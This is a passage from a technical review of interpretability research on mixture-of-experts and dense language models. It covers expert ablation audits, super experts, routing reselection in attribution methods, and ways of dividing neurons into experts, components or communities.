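As a control, Engmann and colleagues replaced the averages over the whole text with the routing weight at each token. In OLMoE's last layer (layer 15), removing the expert with the highest weight did more damage than removing the one with the lowest, with a d of 0.231 (95% interval 0.09 to 0.37, p = 0.0013). None of the other 14 tests of this kind passed the threshold of 0.01, corrected for five layers per model. The researchers conclude that 200 positions were enough to detect a real effect, and that the averages failed because they don't take the specific token into account.

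The contrast is weaker than it looks, because the rank test for this result gave a p-value of 0.019, which also misses the corrected threshold. The accepted result and the rejected one in Qwen1.5-MoE are almost the same size, and applying the same rule to both would have kept both or neither. A d of 0.231 means that removing the expert with the highest weight does more damage than removing the comparison expert about 59% of the time. A large routing weight in a record therefore doesn't show that the prediction depended on that expert.

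### Redundancy between experts

Engmann and colleagues also removed several experts at once from OLMoE at 500 token positions per layer, starting with the expert that had the highest routing weight. The table gives the average rise in loss in nats, the unit for losses that use natural logarithms.

| Layer | 1 of 8 experts removed | 3 removed | 7 removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.009 | 0.016 | 0.028 |
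| 1 | 0.018 | 0.035 | 0.068 |
| 7 | 0.009 | 0.010 | 0.020 |
| 8 | 0.015 | 0.045 | 0.070 |
| 9 | 0.029 | 0.061 | 0.083 |
| 15 | 0.082 | 0.214 | 0.431 |

A rise of 0.083 nats is equivalent to multiplying the probability of the correct token by 0.92, and the rise of 0.431 in layer 15 is equivalent to multiplying it by 0.65. So in the early and middle layers, one expert out of eight does almost as well as all of them on an average token.

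Engmann and colleagues use this to explain why pruning works even though the statistics don't identify the important experts. If removing nearly any expert is harmless, any rule for choosing which ones to remove will look good. This explanation doesn't account for layer 15, where removal does matter but the statistics also failed, with the four values of d ranging from −0.095 to 0.051.

For a few tokens, the experts matter much more than the averages suggest. In layer 15, removing seven experts raised the loss on the median token by less than 0.02 nats, but it raised the loss on the worst-affected 5% of tokens by at least 2.6 nats, which divides their probability by about 14 or more. Even in layer 9, the probability of the worst-affected 5% fell by at least half.

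The audit also measures the prediction only at the position where the expert was removed, so it can't detect effects at later positions. For example, an expert that processes a name early in a sentence may mainly affect predictions at later words, which receive its output through attention.

### Experts that a model cannot do without

Researchers can also remove an expert for every token, which can greatly reduce a model's accuracy. Su, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models*, removed three of the 6,144 experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B. Average accuracy on nine benchmarks fell from 70.2% to 55.0%, and accuracy on grade-school mathematics problems fell from 89.6% to 42.4%. Removing three random experts had no measurable effect. When the model reasoned at length before answering, removing the original three experts reduced its score on harder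 mathematics problems from 88% to 1.4%, and the model repeated itself until it reached the length limit.

The outputs of these three experts peaked at 744, 540 and 430, while the next expert reached only 64. They produce these extreme values mainly on the first token of a text, and the values stay in the residual stream. Later attention layers direct much of their attention to that token, which researchers call an attention sink. Removing the three experts reduced attention to the first token by about 90%.

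The audit would probably have missed such experts. In DeepSeek-V2-Lite they are in layers 3 and 4, but Engmann and colleagues tested layers 1, 7, 13, 20 and 26. A random position is also rarely the first token of a text, and the damage appears at later positions.

An investigator who removed a super expert and tested only mathematics might label it a mathematics expert, although it supports attention on every subject. *Who Does What in Deep Learning?* (2025) ranks a model's experts by their contribution to arithmetic. Removing the bottom 70, about 27% of the total, lowered accuracy by 14%, while removing the top 40 reduced it to zero. Some of those 40 may be necessary for every task.

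*Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency* (2026) includes a control for this problem. A model may answer a question correctly in some languages and wrongly in others, and the paper uses this inconsistency to find experts that matter for that question. After the researchers deactivated those experts, GLM-4.5-Air could no longer answer 69 of 381 questions (18%) in any language. As a control, they deactivated experts chosen for a different question. This had the same effect only 2–3% more often than deactivating random experts, so the method rarely selected experts that every question needs.

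Important neurons may also be spread over many experts. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* describes an experiment in which researchers removed the 10% of neurons that ranked highest for one domain, wherever they were. Without the top-ranked neurons for code, all six models scored at most 0.4% on two programming benchmarks. Removing the same number of unimportant neurons lowered scores by less than five points.

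Even these sets did not correspond purely to subjects. In three of the models, removing neurons chosen using Chinese multiple-choice questions lowered scores on Chinese multiple-choice exams to 27–47%, while removing neurons chosen using other Chinese text lowered them only to 46–77%. The neurons chosen using multiple-choice questions evidently included some that the models use to handle that format.

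### Contributing to an output without being necessary

In the trigger-and-target test of Herbst and colleagues, labelled experts in layers 4 and 9 were usually among the top eight contributors to the target word. This can be true despite the redundancy in OLMoE's early and middle layers, because an expert can contribute to a word's score without having much effect on the loss.

One reason removing an expert may have little effect is that the other contributions may already be enough. Suppose an expert raises the target's logit by 0.3. If the target has a probability of 50%, removing that contribution lowers it to 43% and raises the loss by 0.16 nats. If the target has a probability of 95%, the same removal lowers it to 93% and raises the loss by only 0.02 nats. Athmaram and colleagues found an extreme case when they removed experts from the path for clock times. The model already gave time-related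 tokens a probability of 99.98%, so removing the experts could hardly lower it.

Later layers can also compensate for a removed expert, which is called self-repair. The six layers after layer 9 may restore what the removal took away. The other experts in layer 9 can't compensate, because their input is unchanged and Engmann and colleagues kept their routing weights fixed. In Ahmad and colleagues' dense models, the final normalisation accounted for at most 4.5% of the compensation, so nearly all of it came from other units.

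Layer 15 is the last layer, so only the final normalisation can soften the effect of removing an expert there. This fits the sharp increase in damage at that layer, but the experts' output vectors are also larger later in the network. Removing one expert moved the layer's output by 0.004 in layer 0 and 0.170 in layer 15. Size alone can't explain the damage, because Qwen1.5-MoE shows a similar increase without a comparable signal in its last layer.

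Averaging over ordinary text can also hide the effect of an expert that matters mainly for one subject. If removing an expert raises the loss by 1 nat on 1% of the tokens and doesn't change it on the rest, the average loss rises by only 0.01 nats.

Trained models differ in how redundant they are. For example, removing one expert from a model with a specially designed router cut the probability of "brain" after a medical prompt from 15.6% to 3.9%, according to *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts*.

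### Why a replacement changes later selections

Replacing an expert in one layer changes the input to later routers, which can change which experts they select. Suppose a later router selects the two experts with the highest scores, and its scores for experts A, B and C are 2.00, 1.01 and 1.00. If the replacement lowers B's score by 0.01 and raises C's by 0.01, the router selects A and C instead of A and B. The scores have barely changed, but the layer now adds C's output instead of B's, and the two outputs may point in completely different directions.

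Such near-ties are common, and rounding errors can decide them. *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers* (2025) compares two programs that run the same model with slightly different arithmetic, one for training and one for generating text. It reports that about 10% of routers, or around six per token, selected different experts in the two programs. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, found that the two programs' logits differed only slightly in a dense model but greatly on some tokens in an MoE model. The differences were larger when more layers had selected different experts.

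These switches cause trouble for methods that predict the effect of an intervention instead of carrying it out. Such methods often use gradients. Let t run from 0 (the original expert's output) to 1 (the replacement's), and let f(t) be the score of interest. If later selections change at certain points along the way, then

f(1) − f(0) = ∫ f′(t) dt + Σ (jumps at the switches)

Suppose f rises steadily by 0.1 in total and also jumps by 0.4 at t = 0.6, when a later expert changes. The true effect is 0.5, but adding up the slopes gives 0.1, no matter how many points the researcher samples.

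### Predicting the effect of later selections

In *Understanding MoE Decisions Beyond Gradients*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) developed a correction for these jumps. They tested it on 158 multiple-choice questions with Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma 4 26B-A4B. They replaced a selected expert with an unselected one at the last token of each prompt, in one, two or three chosen layers. They then measured how much this changed the gap between the logits of the correct answer and the highest-scoring alternative.

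Their prediction has three terms:

predicted change = HVP1 + S_nat − S_fix

HVP1 is an estimate from the first and second derivatives, f′(0) + ½f″(0). The other two terms, S_nat and S_fix, come from a simplified model of the network that the researchers build from one ordinary run. This model contains the router scores, the outputs of the candidate experts (including unselected ones), and derivatives that link each layer to the later routers and the final gap. S_nat is its estimate when later routers can choose again, and S_fix is its estimate when they keep their original experts. If HVP1 is 0.10, S_nat is 0.30 and S_fix is 0.12, the prediction is 0.10 + (0.30 − 0.12) = 0.28.

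The baseline in the table uses first and second derivatives at five points between the original output and the replacement. The errors are average absolute errors in logits.

| Model | Benchmark | Average size of the true effect | Baseline error | Error with correction | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6 | MMLU-Pro | 0.1223 | 0.0626 | 0.0250 | 60% |
| Qwen3.6 | SuperGPQA | 0.0990 | 0.0500 | 0.0185 | 63% |
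| Qwen3.6 | Humanity's Last Exam | 0.0768 | 0.0327 | 0.0125 | 62% |
| Gemma 4 | MMLU-Pro | 0.3001 | 0.1144 | 0.0602 | 47% |
| Gemma 4 | SuperGPQA | 0.2264 | 0.0722 | 0.0412 | 43% |
| Gemma 4 | Humanity's Last Exam | 0.2757 | 0.0653 | 0.0507 | 22% |

The reductions of 60% and 47% are for MMLU-Pro, although the paper's abstract gives them as results across the three benchmarks. The correction helped Gemma 4 less on the other two.

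To check that later selections caused the baseline's error, Xu and colleagues reran the real models on 24 of the questions with the later experts fixed but their routing weights still free to change. The baseline's error fell from 0.0553 to 0.0002 on Qwen3.6 and from 0.1215 to 0.0014 on Gemma 4. Increasing the number of sampled points from five to twenty without fixing the experts made almost no difference, as the formula predicts. When the later routers were free, at least one selected different experts in 91.5% of the replacements on Qwen3.6 and 83.5% on Gemma 4.

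With the later experts fixed, the effects kept more than 90% of their average size, but the effect of an individual replacement may be quite different. Reselection can increase some effects and reduce others, which leaves the average size almost unchanged. On Qwen3.6, fixing the later experts changed the effect of an individual replacement by 0.058 on average, more than half the average effect of 0.108. On Gemma 4, the change was about 31% of the average effect.

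The combined effect of several replacements isn't simply the sum of their individual effects either. For each question, Xu and colleagues tried to identify which five of 32 combinations of replacements had the largest effects. On Qwen3.6, adding up the measured effects of the single replacements identified 69% of these top combinations, while the corrected prediction identified 79%.

The correction doesn't yet save time. It takes about 112 seconds for 32 combinations on one Qwen3.6 prompt, while running the edited model on all of them takes 2.3 seconds. It also helped less with the 16-bit arithmetic that developers commonly use, reducing the error on MMLU-Pro by only 6% for Qwen3.6 and 14% for Gemma 4. For now, the experiment is most useful as evidence of how expert replacements take effect. Running the edited model, where possible, is a better way to measure the effect.

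### Fixed and recomputed routing

Whether to fix later selections depends on the question. Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, argues that attribution scores have no fixed meaning until the researcher specifies five things, which together make up the contract:

- the score to explain, such as a logit or a probability
- what to hold fixed
- the output to explain, such as one token or a whole answer
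- the process that generates the output
- the features that can receive credit

Nguyen developed the contract for crediting input tokens, but it applies equally well to experts. Removing an expert while keeping later selections fixed measures what the expert's output did within the computation that took place. If later selections are free to change, the removal measures how the output would have changed if the model had run without the expert. An expert may correctly score high on one measure and not on the other.

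Nguyen tested the effect of this choice on OLMoE with Integrated Gradients, a method that moves the input in steps from an all-zero vector to the real one and adds up the gradients. For a smooth function, the credits should add up to the total change in the score. Nguyen measured the discrepancy on 60 questions as a percentage of that change. When the router reselected experts at each step, the median discrepancy was 56% with 20 steps, 121% with 50 and 47% with 200. When the experts were fixed to those selected for the real input, the median fell from 37% with 50 steps to 17% with 200. Smaller tests on Qwen1.5-MoE and Mixtral also showed large, irregular discrepancies when the router reselected experts.

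The credits were still useful when they did not add up. For 91% of the outputs tested, deleting input tokens in order of their credit lowered the score faster than deleting them in random order. But the choice of score mattered. Ranking the prompt tokens by their effect on a word's logit and by their effect on the same word's probability gave rank correlations of only 0.62. An attribution to an expert could well be just as sensitive to this choice, so it should be reported with the score used.

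### Routing changes that alter attention

Changing the experts used in one layer can change attention in later layers, even when later experts are held fixed. In *Attention-Aware Routing*, Kosmopoulou, Tsetsilas and colleagues (2026) gave OLMoE's routers extra information about recent attention and trained only the routing parameters, so any change in attention had to come from the new routing. They found that routing changes in one layer strengthened attention sinks in the next, because the expert outputs had changed the residual stream, which the next attention layer takes as input.

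Accuracy on grade-school mathematics problems was 3.37 percentage points higher with the new routers than with routers trained without the attention information. The effect depended on depth, and adding the information at every layer could make the model worse at recalling facts.

This training changed the routing of many tokens at once, so it does not show how much a single replacement would alter attention. But the results do indicate that experts can influence later tokens without contributing directly to those tokens' scores. Super experts are the extreme case, since a few of them create the attention sink that later layers depend on.

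### Testing one expert on one output

Suppose an investigator suspects that an expert in layer 9 led a model to complete "the elephant in the" with "room". These studies suggest the following procedure:

1. Choose a rival word, such as "house", and use the gap between the two logits as the score. Unlike a probability, the gap can still fall when the model is almost certain.
2. Run the model normally in 32-bit arithmetic. Save the experts selected in every layer, their routing weights and the suspected expert's output, and calculate its direct effect on the gap.
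3. Repeat the run without any edit, using the same software and batch size as in the later tests. The variation in the gap is the noise level.
4. Set the expert's output to zero at the chosen token and leave the other experts' routing weights unchanged. Measure the gap once with all later selections fixed to the saved ones, and once with the later routers free.
5. Repeat step 4 with the expert's average output instead of zero, and then with the router's next choice in the expert's place. Keep the total routing weight constant.
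6. Remove each of the other selected experts in turn. Also replace the suspected expert's contribution with a random vector of the same length.
7. Test the removal on unrelated outputs, to rule out an expert that the model needs for everything.
8. Repeat the whole test on other sentences that call for the same kind of completion, and on sentences with the same format that don't.
9. Remove the expert together with others that promote the same word, and compare this with removing equally many random experts.

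Replacing experts can make the whole layer's output larger or smaller unless the total weight of the selected experts stays constant. When Athmaram and colleagues forced OLMoE onto the path for clock times, that total rose from about 0.4 to 0.98, and the share of digits in the text stayed at 4%. When they restored the original total, the share of digits rose to 28%.

The results of steps 2 and 4 can point to different explanations. The numbers below are invented, and the noise level is 0.02.

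| Direct effect on the gap | Change with later experts fixed | Change with later experts free | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | −0.39 | −0.38 | The expert supported the word directly, and nothing made up for its loss |
| 0.40 | −0.06 | −0.05 | The expert supported the word, but later layers made up for most of the loss |
| 0.40 | −0.39 | −0.05 | Newly selected later experts made up for most of the loss |
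| 0.01 | −0.35 | −0.36 | The expert worked through later layers |
| 0.01 | −0.01 | −0.30 | The removal mattered only because later routers chose other experts |

In the last case, the expert's output mattered only because it kept the later routers' choices of experts unchanged, so it would be misleading to say that the expert produced the word or supplied information for it.

The controls test whether any of these explanations is specific to the suspected expert. If removing the other seven experts lowers the gap just as much, the model depended on the layer and not on that expert in particular. If replacing the expert's output with a random vector has the same effect as replacing it with zero, the loss of the expert's contribution probably caused the change. If the random vector does much more damage, it adds its own disturbance and is a poor substitute.

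A result from one sentence applies only to that sentence. To claim that the expert generally helps with such completions, the investigator should compare it with another selected expert on many sentences and report the median and worst cases as well as the average. With a paired test at the 5% level, about 30 sentences give an 80% chance of detecting an effect size d of 0.5. Detecting an effect as small as the one in OLMoE's last layer would take about 150 sentences.

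## Dividing the neurons of a dense network after training

Researchers can also try to divide a dense network after training. Some sort the existing neurons into groups, some train a divided layer to imitate the original, and others split the weight matrices. Their results bear on whether a network needs separate experts for its neurons to be readable.

### Grouping neurons that fire together

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2021) observed in *MoEfication* that a dense feed-forward layer uses few of its neurons for any one input. They studied T5, a family of language models from Google whose feed-forward neurons output zero whenever their weighted sum is negative. In a version with 700 million parameters, 90% of inputs activated fewer than 5% of the neurons. The inactive neurons added nothing to the output, so a program that knew in advance which ones they were could skip them without changing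 the result.

Zhang and colleagues made the prediction easier by sorting each layer's neurons into groups of 32, which they treated as experts. They tried two ways of forming the groups. One puts neurons with similar input weights together. The other links every pair of neurons n and m with a strength of

Σ hₙ(x) hₘ(x), summed over the inputs x on which both are active

and then cuts the neurons into equal groups so that the strong links stay inside them. For example, suppose a layer has six neurons with these values on four tokens:

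| Token | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neuron 4 | Neuron 5 | Neuron 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Second | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Third | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Fourth | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

The link between neurons 1 and 3 has a strength of 2 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 4. Neurons 1 and 6 are active together only on the fourth token, so their link has a strength of 1 × 2 = 2. The strengths of all the links add up to 24. Putting the odd-numbered neurons in one group and the even-numbered ones in the other keeps 20 of the 24 inside the groups, while splitting the neurons into 1–3 and 4–6 keeps only 8.

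Suppose the layer runs only the group with the larger total activation. With the odd and even groups, the layer loses no output on the first three tokens. On the fourth, the even group has the larger total, 4 to 1, so the layer loses the output of neuron 1. With the groups 1–3 and 4–6, the layer loses some output on every token.

Computing these totals requires running the neurons, so Zhang and colleagues trained a small router to predict them from the layer's input. If all the groups run, the output is identical to the original layer's, because grouping only reorders the neurons. But the router's target leaves out the length of each neuron's output vector, so the layer could drop a weakly active neuron whose output vector is long.

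Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned T5 models for particular tasks and found that the models kept more than 95% of their performance when using 10–30% of their feed-forward parameters. The table gives accuracy for the 700-million-parameter model using 20% of these parameters. The "ideal" row shows accuracy when groups are selected by their true activations instead of the router's predictions.

| Groups | Selection | Sentiment | Inference between sentences | Reading comprehension |
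|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original layer | – | 96.2 | 89.5 | 81.3 |
| Co-activation | Router | 95.4 | 87.5 | 79.0 |
| Similar weights | Router | 95.9 | 87.5 | 78.7 |
| Arbitrary | Router | 94.1 | 84.1 | 75.0 |
| Arbitrary | Ideal | 95.9 | 87.3 | 80.0 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that transformers learn functional partitions during ordinary training. The last row weakens this conclusion, because arbitrary groups came within about two points of the original when they were selected well. Most of the retained accuracy must come from the layer's low activity, not from the groups being real units. Sensible groups mainly help the router, which gained up to four points from them.

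These groups had no load balancing, and in the smallest T5 model their use was uneven. When a fifth of the groups ran on each input, some groups ran on more than 80% of inputs and others on fewer than 10%. Inputs resembled each other in the rarely used groups but not in the busiest ones.

The method depends on neurons outputting exactly zero. BERT uses a smoother activation function, so Zhang and colleagues had to replace that function and train the model a little further before applying the method. Many current language models also use smooth functions, so dropping a group of neurons from one of them nearly always removes some nonzero outputs.

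### A Mixture of Decoders

Another approach is to train a new layer to imitate the dense one. A transcoder does this with a much wider layer, often tens of thousands of neurons, of which only K are active on each token. Each active neuron adds a multiple of a fixed vector to the output, so once the K neurons are chosen, the output can vary in at most K directions. Transcoders with a small K are the easiest to interpret, but they tend to imitate the original layer poorly.

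Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Interpretability Without Sacrifice*, designed the Mixture of Decoders (MxD) to avoid this trade-off. An MxD layer keeps as many hidden neurons as the original and runs all of them, which gives a vector z. A router then selects K of N experts, and each selected expert n applies its own matrix to z:

y = Σ aₙ Wₙᵀz

Here aₙ is the expert's routing weight. Storing a full matrix for each expert would be impractical. The MxD for one layer of GPT-2 has 21,490 experts, and each matrix has 3,072 × 768 entries, so the matrices would hold 50.7 billion numbers, in a model with 124 million parameters. Oldfield and colleagues instead build every matrix from one shared matrix D and a short vector cₙ:

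Wₙ = D diag(cₙ)

Multiplying by diag(cₙ) rescales each column of D by the matching entry of cₙ. An expert therefore needs only 768 numbers of its own, and D and all the vectors together hold about 18.9 million. The layer's output simplifies to

y = (Σ aₙcₙ) ∗ (Dᵀz)

where ∗ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. Suppose Dᵀz is (4, −2), and two experts with weights of 0.6 and 0.4 have the vectors (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 3). The first expert adds 0.6 × (4, −1) = (2.4, −0.6) and the second adds 0.4 × (2, −6) = (0.8, −2.4), for a total of (3.2, −3.0).

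The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions its output can take. If cₙ has no zeros, dividing the columns by its entries recovers D, so no direction has been lost:

rank(Wₙ) = rank(D)

Each expert can therefore have the full rank of the original layer's output matrix, unlike Oldfield's earlier multilinear experts, which save parameters by having low rank. A single transcoder neuron has rank 1.

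Even with full rank, the experts are not independent, because on any one token they all rescale the same vector, Dᵀz. No expert can make a zero entry of that vector nonzero. The hidden vector z also remains dense, so an investigator who knows which experts ran still has the original problem of working out what thousands of active neurons contributed to z.

Oldfield and colleagues trained MxDs with up to 86,015 experts per layer to replace layers in GPT-2, two Pythia models and Llama-3.2-3B, and compared them with transcoders that had almost the same number of parameters. The language model had a lower loss with an MxD than with a transcoder at every K tested, and its loss with the MxD stayed about the same as K fell. The MxD's errors in reproducing the original layer's output were up to ten times smaller than the transcoder's. MxDs also did better than skip transcoders, which add a direct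 linear path from input to output and had 10 million more parameters in the Llama model.

The comparison favours MxDs in one way, because K counts different things in the two designs. With K = 32, a transcoder runs 32 hidden neurons, while the GPT-2 MxD runs 32 experts and all 3,072 hidden neurons. The results show that a layer with sparse routing can imitate a dense layer well, but not that a sparse explanation has become equally accurate.

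The experts were about as easy to interpret as transcoder neurons. Oldfield and colleagues tested how well a single expert's score predicted known properties of a text, such as the category of a news story, much as researchers have done with single neurons in k-sparse probing, and the two designs did similarly well. The numbers of experts and neurons to search were also similar, so this comparison avoids the advantage that MoE models had over dense ones in the study by Herbst and colleagues.

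Oldfield and colleagues also steered the models by greatly strengthening one expert at a time and letting the model continue the phrase "Let's talk about". Two other language models rated the continuations for a shared theme and for fluency, and MxDs and transcoders again had similar scores. One expert in the trained layers acted as a shared expert, performing a common transformation, although it wasn't designed to. Layers trained without a shared expert did only slightly worse.

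### Splitting the weight matrices

Parameter decomposition doesn't take neurons or experts as its units. It writes each weight matrix as a sum of simple matrices, each made from two vectors:

W ≈ Σ u_c v_cᵀ

Component c multiplies the input by v_c to get a single number, then adds that multiple of u_c to the output. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026), which presents a version intended for larger models, calls v_c the direction a component reads and u_c the direction it writes.

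For example, let W have the rows (1, 1) and (1, −1). W is the sum of two components, one that reads the direction (1, 1) and writes to (1, 0), and one that reads (1, −1) and writes to (0, 1). The input (2, 2) has a dot product of 4 with the first component's reading direction and 0 with the second's, so the output is (4, 0). The calculation used every number in W, but the first component alone accounts for the output.

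There are infinitely many ways to split a matrix like this, so the training objective has to pick out a useful one. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) sets three aims. The components should add up to the original parameters, as few as possible should be needed on any input, and each should be simple. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) adds the requirement that the unneeded components can be removed in any combination.

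Suppose component A raises a logit by 2 and component B lowers it by 2. Removing both leaves the logit unchanged, so a test that removed them together would count both as unneeded. Removing A alone lowers the logit by 2, so both are needed under the stricter requirement.

To apply this requirement, Bushnaq and colleagues train a separate network that gives each component an importance g between 0 and 1 at each token. They then multiply the component by a number between g and 1. A component with g = 1 stays intact, while one with g = 0 may be present, absent or anything in between. Their objective is a weighted sum of five penalties:

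- the change in the model's predictions when the multipliers are random
- the change in predictions when an adversary, a search by gradient ascent, looks for the most damaging multipliers
- the total importance of all components, which keeps the number in use small
- an extra charge for components that are important on many tokens, which encourages the method to split a component with two unrelated jobs
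- the difference between the original matrices and the sum of the components

The decomposed model has only four layers and 67 million parameters. Its 24 weight matrices, including those of the attention layers, yielded 9,972 components that were ever important. On average, 205 of them (2.1%) were important at a given token. The table gives the loss when different components run. Its last column gives the share of the original training computation that the model had needed to reach the same loss.

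| Components running | Loss | Share of training computation |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All components | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unneeded ones partly removed at random | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only those with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only those with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

The rise in loss from 2.71 to 2.94 lowers the probability of the correct token by about 21% on average, so the components that the method labels unneeded still contribute to the model's predictions. Removing certain combinations of them also changes those predictions greatly. When the adversary searched for 20 steps, the predictions diverged from the original by 0.83 (measured by KL divergence, which is 0 for identical predictions). After 160 steps, the divergence was 25. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete resistance to such a search would not necessarily be desirable, but they don't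 claim to have settled how much resistance a faithful decomposition should have.

They also compared their components with transcoders in the feed-forward layers. The components gave a lower loss for the same number of active units when each method used its usual training objective. This advantage disappeared when the objectives were matched, but the components performed better when the test differed from the training.

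The method is useful for tracing outputs mainly because it also covers attention. Many attention components spread over several heads, so a list of heads or a record of experts wouldn't identify them. Bushnaq and colleagues also used their understanding of some components to edit by hand how the model predicts words for emotions. But the model is hundreds of times smaller than the MoE models researchers usually study, so decomposing it successfully doesn't show that the method works for large ones.

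### Goodfire's study of single neurons

All these methods assume that individual neurons are poor units. Researchers at Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of AI models, dispute this. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay offered as a working hypothesis, Cammarata argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for the best-known tangled neurons in an early image model, and that architectural problems and weak tools made them look worse than they were.

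The technical study followed in November. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, tested whether neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B are sparse, briefly describable and predictable:

| Property | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse | Remove the weakest 92.2% of expert neuron activations in each run | Loss rose by 2.9% |
| Briefly describable | Group each neuron's strong activations by their role in the surrounding computation | Most neurons had one role, or one that mattered far more than the rest |
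| Predictable | Have a language model judge from a description whether the neuron fires in a passage | 95% accuracy against random text |
| Predictable | Replace the neuron's strong activations with values simulated from the description | Restored 73% of the damage from removing the neuron, relative to the most that could be restored |

AI agents wrote the descriptions after running experiments on the neurons. A language model could also use a description to write text that made the neuron fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

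The results apply mainly to a neuron's strongest activations, roughly the top and bottom 3%. Tigges and colleagues found that the model depends most on these and that descriptions fit them best. The 95% figure also comes from an easy comparison with random text, which rarely resembles what a neuron responds to. If a neuron fires in 1% of ordinary passages, and the judge is right 95% of the time both when it fires and when it doesn't, the neuron would fire in only about 16% of the passages the judge selects. The simulation is the better test because it checks whether the description captures what the rest of the model uses.

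Tigges and colleagues added no partition of their own, but Qwen3.6-35B-A3B is an MoE model, and the neurons in the first test were inside the experts that its router had selected. The results could therefore mean that neurons are readable in any large model, or that they are readable here because training divided them among experts. Someone would have to run the same tests on a comparable dense model to find out which explanation is right.

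Other work gives some of the missing evidence. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that feed-forward neurons are as sparse a set of units as sparse autoencoder features. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines what neurons add to the residual stream as well as what activates them. One neuron in the dense model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct responds to inputs that look unrelated but adds "John" in each case, whether the text calls for John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, or the Gospel writer John. In the sampled cases, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

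So a network can have some readable neurons without experts, and the strong claim that division is necessary looks wrong, though division may still help. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a reply to Goodfire, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons 17 dense and six MoE models must keep on each token to limit the rise in loss to 2.9%. Within each dense family, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, while the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000.

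The Qwen model needed 12% when neurons in the shared expert were counted too. Goodfire's figure was 7.8% because the original test left the whole shared expert running and did not count it. Every Gemma 3 model needed more than 12%, but Qwen and Gemma differ in much more than their use of experts.

The same reply also gives a reason to doubt that experts make the neurons themselves more selective. Neurons in experts looked unusually selective only on the tokens that the router sent them. When inneratom-ai sorted the same tokens in two MoE models with a standard clustering algorithm instead of the router, the neurons looked almost as selective. Much of the apparent selectivity in those models therefore came from sorting the tokens beforehand. The same concern applies to the probing results of Herbst and colleagues. The check did not cover Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, where routing depends much less on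 the token's identity.

Perfect descriptions of every neuron would remove one reason for dividing a network. An investigator would still need a way to group the neurons, because nobody could read 286,000 descriptions to explain one token.

### Groups that recur across prompts

Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, let the model's own behaviour determine the groups. They ran the dense model Llama-3.1-8B on 10 million prompts and scored each neuron j at the last token by

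|hⱼ × ∂ log p / ∂hⱼ|

where p is the probability of the model's top prediction. This estimates how much the neuron affected the prediction, whereas MoEfication considers only how active it was. They linked neurons that ranked among the top five of their layers on the same prompts more often than chance would predict, then used an algorithm to find closely linked groups, which they call communities. Unlike an expert, a community can extend over many layers.

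The researchers tested the communities on new prompts. Removing a community had to change the predictions substantially, and removing all the neurons in the layers tested had to do the same. Keeping the community but removing the other neurons in those layers had to leave the predictions nearly unchanged. When removing all the neurons or all but the community, the researchers spared a few neurons that are important on a large share of prompts, much like shared experts.

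One community consists of six neurons in six layers that, after "an", favour words beginning with a vowel. Removing them changed the predictions by a median KL divergence of 4.99. Keeping only these six and four of the always-important neurons, out of the 86,016 neurons in those layers, changed the predictions by 0.053. Removing any one of the six had almost no effect, so testing them one at a time would have suggested that none mattered. In a community for copying names from earlier in the text, by contrast, one neuron was indispensable.

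Communities of up to 128 neurons passed all the tests in at least one layer on 10.3% of prompts, and in at least 12 layers on 3.3%. Most of the model's behaviour therefore remains outside these communities, although the method looks only at the last token and may miss other communities. A language model labelled 42% of the communities as completing common phrases and 9% as promoting the vocabulary of a topic. The labels are rough, but they are consistent with Herbst and colleagues' view that experts perform narrow tasks instead of covering subjects.

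### Stability and faithfulness of the divisions

The evidence so far suggests that different methods don't find the same division of a network, as they should if it had one natural division. The community-finding algorithm has a setting for how finely it divides the neurons. Groups from the best single setting explained 5.7% of prompts, and pooling groups from six settings raised this to 10.3%, so different settings must have produced substantially different useful groups. Shilov and colleagues also report that the groups are sensitive to the texts used to find them. In MoEfication, two quite different ways of grouping gave almost the same accuracy, so we can't use accuracy to decide which grouping is right.

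Whether neurons are grouped by activity or by effect matters more. In a smaller comparison, communities based on effects explained 9.9% of prompts. Those based on activity alone explained 2.5–2.7%, no better than the 2.9% obtained by shuffling neurons between the effect-based communities. MoEfication could succeed with activity because it kept a fifth of each layer running and only had to include most of the active neurons. Finding a few dozen neurons that account for a prediction is much harder.

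Agreement is better for individual neurons than for groups. An earlier study by Feucht and colleagues used a different method to find neurons for arithmetic in layer 18 of the same Llama model. The 40 neurons in that layer ranked highest by Shilov and colleagues' score included 17 of the 28 that the earlier study found for addition and 14 of the 15 it found for questions about weekdays. The layer has more than 14,000 neurons, so even one match would rarely occur by chance.

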